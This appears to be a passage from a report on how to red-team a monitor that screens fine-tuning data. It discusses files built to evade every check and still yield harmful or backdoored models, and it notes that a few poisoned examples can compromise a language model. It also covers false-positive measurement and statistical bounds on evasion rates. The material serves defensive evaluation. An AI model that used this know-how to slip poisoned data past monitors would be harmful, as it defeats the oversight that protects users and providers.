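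A test of the monitor should mainly report the share of attempts that pass every check and still produce a harmful model. Suppose the testers submit 100 files, 40 pass, and 10 of the resulting models are harmful. The monitor has failed in 10 cases, because the other 30 files passed only by losing their harmful effect. Counting the harmful examples that a filter catches can make the filter look more effective than it is. A filter that removed 99% of 1,000 harmful examples would leave 10, and in 2023 that was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests.

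Testers can't use the provider's own safety test to decide which models are harmful, because that test is also being evaluated. They know what they tried to teach the model, including any trigger, so they can write a separate test for that behaviour. Some of the harms should be missing from the monitor's reference set, and some should have broad effects that go beyond the subject of the data. The files should also vary in size. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad examples needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as datasets grow. Those examples could therefore be a very small share of a large file.

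The same test should include benign fine-tuning jobs, scored with the same thresholds. Otherwise, a provider could block every evasive file by making the monitor so strict that it also rejected recipes and contracts. If the provider changes the monitor after seeing how the testers got through, it should measure the false positive rate again. It should also give the testers another turn, since the files that exposed the old weakness can't show whether the new version has a different one.

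Testers should also report how much effort they spent, because a monitor that fails after three attempts is much weaker than one that fails after 3,000. Even if 20 independent attempts to evade the monitor all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts. Those attempts would have to include many different strategies, because testing 300 versions of one idea provides little evidence about whether a different idea would work.
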